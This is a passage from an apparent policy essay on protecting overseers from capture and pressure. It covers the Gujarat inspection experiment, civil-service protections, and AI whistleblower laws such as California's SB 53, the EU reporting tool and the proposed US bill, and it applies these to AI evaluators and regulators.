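All of these limits reduce corruption but also prevent some useful judgment. In Gujarat, officials' judgment about which factories to inspect turned out to be valuable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state pollution board to test whether more frequent inspections would reduce pollution if officials could not choose where the extra ones went (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018).

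*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, J-PAL's summary of the design, reports that the experiment covered 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of them to extra inspections. Each of these plants was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. An environmental engineer and a scientist from the board carried out the visits.

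The plants in this group received more than twice as many inspections as the others, but complied only slightly more often. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose. When the board could choose, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. It might visit one of these ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year.

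The researchers then modeled how the board picks its targets and how plants respond, and used the experiment to estimate the model's main parameters. In simulations, inspections that the board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This figure depends on the model, but the finding that random inspections caught fewer extreme violators comes directly from the experiment.

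We can use the threefold difference to estimate how much corruption would make random inspections better. Suppose a random inspection achieves one unit of reduction and a chosen one achieves three. If plants bribed officials to waste a share c of the chosen inspections on harmless targets, the chosen inspections would average 3(1 − c) units, which falls to one when c is two-thirds. Random inspections would therefore be better only if bribes wasted more than two-thirds of the board's chosen inspections, though the threshold would be lower if the dirtiest plants were the ones paying.

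The board's information was still poor, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A mixed system might provide some of that information. If the board chose 80 percent of inspections and a lottery chose the rest, the average reduction would be 2.6 units instead of 3, or 13 percent less, but the random visits would show whether the board kept overlooking certain dirty plants.

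In the same state, choosing auditors at random was part of a reform that led them to report much more honestly. The two experiments are compatible because letting plants choose their auditors mainly served the plants, while letting the board choose which plants to inspect used what its staff knew about pollution. For AI, this suggests choosing a model's evaluator by lottery where possible, but leaving the evaluator free to investigate whatever looks suspicious. A fixed list of tests would be harder to corrupt, but the developer would know what to prepare for.

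Strict rules also call for caution because they can create waste themselves. In a study of Italian public purchasing cited by the World Bank, Bandiera and colleagues estimated that at least 82 percent of waste came from inefficiency, such as lack of skill or excessive regulation. If other governments are similar, a safeguard that slows every honest purchase could easily cost more than the bribes it prevents.

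### Pressure that a limited override does not remove

Limiting the override makes a corrupt decision less valuable, but it does not protect an overseer who is afraid. In Anton's tender, a threat of harm worth 5,000 would reduce the smallest bribe the reviewer would accept from 6,000 to 1,000. The stop is worth 2,000 to the rival, which is more than that bribe.

A superior may not need to pay the reviewer. If refusing gives the reviewer a 50 percent chance of losing a job worth 40,000 to him, it costs him 20,000 on average, while going along costs him 6,000.

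Protection from dismissal can help, but only if the government can still remove corrupt overseers. Suppose that the chance of detection and punishment is 20 percent, so the reviewer risks 12,000 by agreeing to a stop worth 2,000 to him. Refusing would put his job at risk, an expected loss of 20,000, so he agrees. A rule requiring his superiors to prove misconduct to an independent panel before dismissing him might lower the chance of losing his job for refusing to 5 percent. It might also lower the chance that he is punished when guilty to 15 percent. He would then risk 9,000 by agreeing, against 4,000 in favor, so he would refuse. But if the panel were so slow or lenient that the chance of punishment fell to 5 percent, he would risk only 3,000 and would agree again.

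Superiors who cannot dismiss an official can often move her to a worse post. India's constitution strongly protects civil servants from dismissal, but state governments can transfer them easily. Haryana transferred Ashok Khemka, an official known for challenging questionable land deals, more than 50 times during his career. A fixed term in each post would have protected him better than a guarantee of employment. But it would also have given him more time to form the long relationships that rotation is meant to break up.

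A lawsuit can frighten an overseer even if she is likely to win, because a year of legal fees may exceed her salary. The government can remove most of this threat by paying for her defense, unless the government itself wants her to give in.

Orders from superiors are harder to deal with, because an agency cannot work if staff ignore every instruction they dislike. German law compromises by requiring a civil servant who thinks an order is unlawful to object to her superior and then, if he insists, to the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, she normally has to carry it out, but she can demand the confirmation in writing and is no longer responsible for the order's legality. This procedure doesn't stop a determined minister, but it creates a record of who made the decision.

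Limiting the override does not protect overseers from violence. In 2017, attackers threw acid in the face of Novel Baswedan, a senior investigator at Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission, and badly damaged his eyesight. A court later convicted two police officers. Guards help, but sharing knowledge of a case among several investigators may help more, since attacking one of them would then do less to stop the investigation.

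### Protection for people who report AI risks

An overseer under pressure needs somewhere to report it. Corrupt decisions are more likely to be detected if colleagues can also report safely. Both kinds of reporting are difficult in AI companies, partly because employees may have a lot of money at stake. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

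California has since passed a law on the subject, the EU has opened a reporting channel, and members of Congress have proposed a federal law.

| Measure | Who it covers | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers' employees, with wider rights for those who handle serious safety risks | Breaches of the law and, for the second group, catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |
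| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to certain AI providers | Breaches of the AI Act | Open since November 2025 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law and serious dangers to the public | Proposed |

SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. According to its text on FindLaw, a developer may not punish a covered employee for telling California's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. Directors see the reports at least quarterly, but a director does not see any report that accuses them.

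The law makes retaliation fairly easy to prove. An employee only has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also temporarily halt the punishment, and must consider whether the case would frighten other employees into silence.

But many people fall outside these protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that when nobody has broken the law, only employees responsible for dealing with the most serious safety incidents are protected for reporting a catastrophic risk. It adds that it is unclear how many employees this includes. Contractors and outside evaluators get no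 protection, although developers often use them to test models.

The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through one of a few specific causes such as help with a weapon or a model escaping control. An employee who sees an early warning sign can seldom estimate the number of victims. If a developer retaliates, the state can fine it up to $10,000. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for a large developer, takes in that much in about ten minutes. LawAI notes that a lawsuit by the employee could cost a company more.

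The EU's whistleblower tool is open to contractors, shareholders and board members as well as employees, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). The European Commission says they can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to the law journal eucrim, the AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

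For the tool's first eight months, its users had to rely mainly on confidentiality, because the EU's general protection against retaliation did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. The AI Office began enforcing the Act that day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The tool covers providers of general-purpose models and other systems the office oversees. An official who oversees a hiring system in a national ministry would probably have to report to a national authority, which may be part of the same government.

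Federal protection for AI whistleblowers in the United States is still a proposal. Senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 and referred it to a committee. In June 2026, two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section.

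The federal bill's main advantage over SB 53 is that it covers any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, with no minimum number of victims. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point out that it protects an employee who reports such a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. The bill doesn't define this phrase, so a company could set up a committee, call that a response and argue that the employee has no protection.

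The bill's omission of outside evaluators is more serious for capture. Suppose an evaluator learns that a developer has shown regulators only its best test results. The developer doesn't employ her, so under a plain reading of the bill she has no claim against it if it retaliates. It could tell her employer that it won't work with them again while she is there. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and extending the ban on retaliation to companies that can influence their work.

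The history of American financial law suggests that such gaps matter. After the Enron scandal, Congress protected employees of public companies who reported fraud. According to two senators who had worked on that law, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries' employees in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended the protection to contractors' employees in 2014.

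Even a covered employee may find it hard to prove why she lost her job. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell who is right. Gitau and colleagues suggest presuming retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can show otherwise. That would help honest employees, but an employee who expected to be fired for good reasons could also file a report to make the firing harder.

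### When the government is the source of the pressure

Most of these protections rely on a government to enforce them, so they are weakest when the government wants the overseer to give in. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse in federal departments. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. Eight of them sued, and that September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by dismissing them. She did not reinstate them, partly because he could give the notice and dismiss them again.

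A government can also remove overseers through an apparently neutral procedure, even a test like those that helped keep patrons out of civil service hiring. In 2019 Indonesia changed the law to make the staff of its anti-corruption commission civil servants. As part of the change, employees had to take a civic knowledge test, and in 2021 the commission dismissed 57 who had failed, including experienced investigators such as Novel Baswedan. Its leaders said they were applying the rules. Critics said the test was a way to remove independent investigators, and the national Ombudsman found serious faults in how officials had run it.

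Foreign support offers only temporary protection. Guatemala let a UN-backed commission with a foreign head investigate corruption, and its work helped bring down a president in 2015. A later president, whom the commission was also investigating, barred its head from the country in 2018 and let its mandate expire the following year.

A more promising approach is to divide control of the overseer, so that one body appoints her, another can remove her and a third sets her budget. A minister would then have to persuade several institutions to act against her, which would take longer and be more visible than a single dismissal. This protection fails if the same party controls all of them.

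The proposed AI regulators would have only some of this protection. Under the SAFE AI Act, a Commerce Secretary who wanted a model released could ignore a bad result from the government's evaluators. If the evaluators' findings went automatically to both parties' members on a congressional committee, those members would at least know that the Secretary had ignored them. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely instead on independent verification organizations. A president cannot dismiss these organizations' staff, but the organizations may depend on developers for income or access.

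Employees who are worried about how the government uses AI have less protection. LawAI notes that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The federal bill would protect reports to any member of Congress, so employees could report concerns without going through the executive branch. But to prove retaliation, they would still have to start by filing a complaint with the Labor Secretary, who works for the president.

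### Secrecy and openness

Overseers are safer from threats when nobody knows who they are, but the public then can't see whom they favor. In the 1990s, Colombia tried drug and terrorism cases before "faceless" judges, whose identities the state hid from the defendants. This made the judges harder to kill or bribe. It also meant that a defendant could not object that his judge was an enemy or had taken money from the other side. Peru used a similar system, and in 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that it had violated defendants' right to a fair trial.

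California's *SB 53* has the same conflict. It exempts covered employees' reports and developers' reports of serious incidents from the state's public records law. This protects people whom a developer could identify from a report's details, but it also makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether the attorney general has ignored a warning, perhaps because the developer has friends in the state government. Publishing the number of reports, how long each took and whether it led to an investigation would reveal much less about the people who made them than publishing the reports themselves.

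For routine decisions, an agency could publish each override under the reviewer's permanent code number. Outsiders could then notice that reviewer 17 keeps disqualifying the same firm's competitors, and ask a court or auditor to identify the reviewer. This would work for hundreds of tender reviewers, but not for a handful of AI evaluators, because a developer knows whose staff have been in its offices and could work out who is behind each number.

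When anonymity is impossible, hiding individual votes may be an alternative. Judges on the EU's Court of Justice serve six-year terms and need their government's support for another, but the court issues a single judgment without dissents, so a government can't tell how its own judge voted. But a captured judge can hide behind the same secrecy. The European Court of Human Rights instead lets judges publish dissents under their own names, and since 2010 has given them a single nine-year term, so no government can punish them by refusing to renew it. Members of a panel of AI evaluators could also serve single terms, but they would still have to find work afterwards, quite possibly with the companies they had judged.
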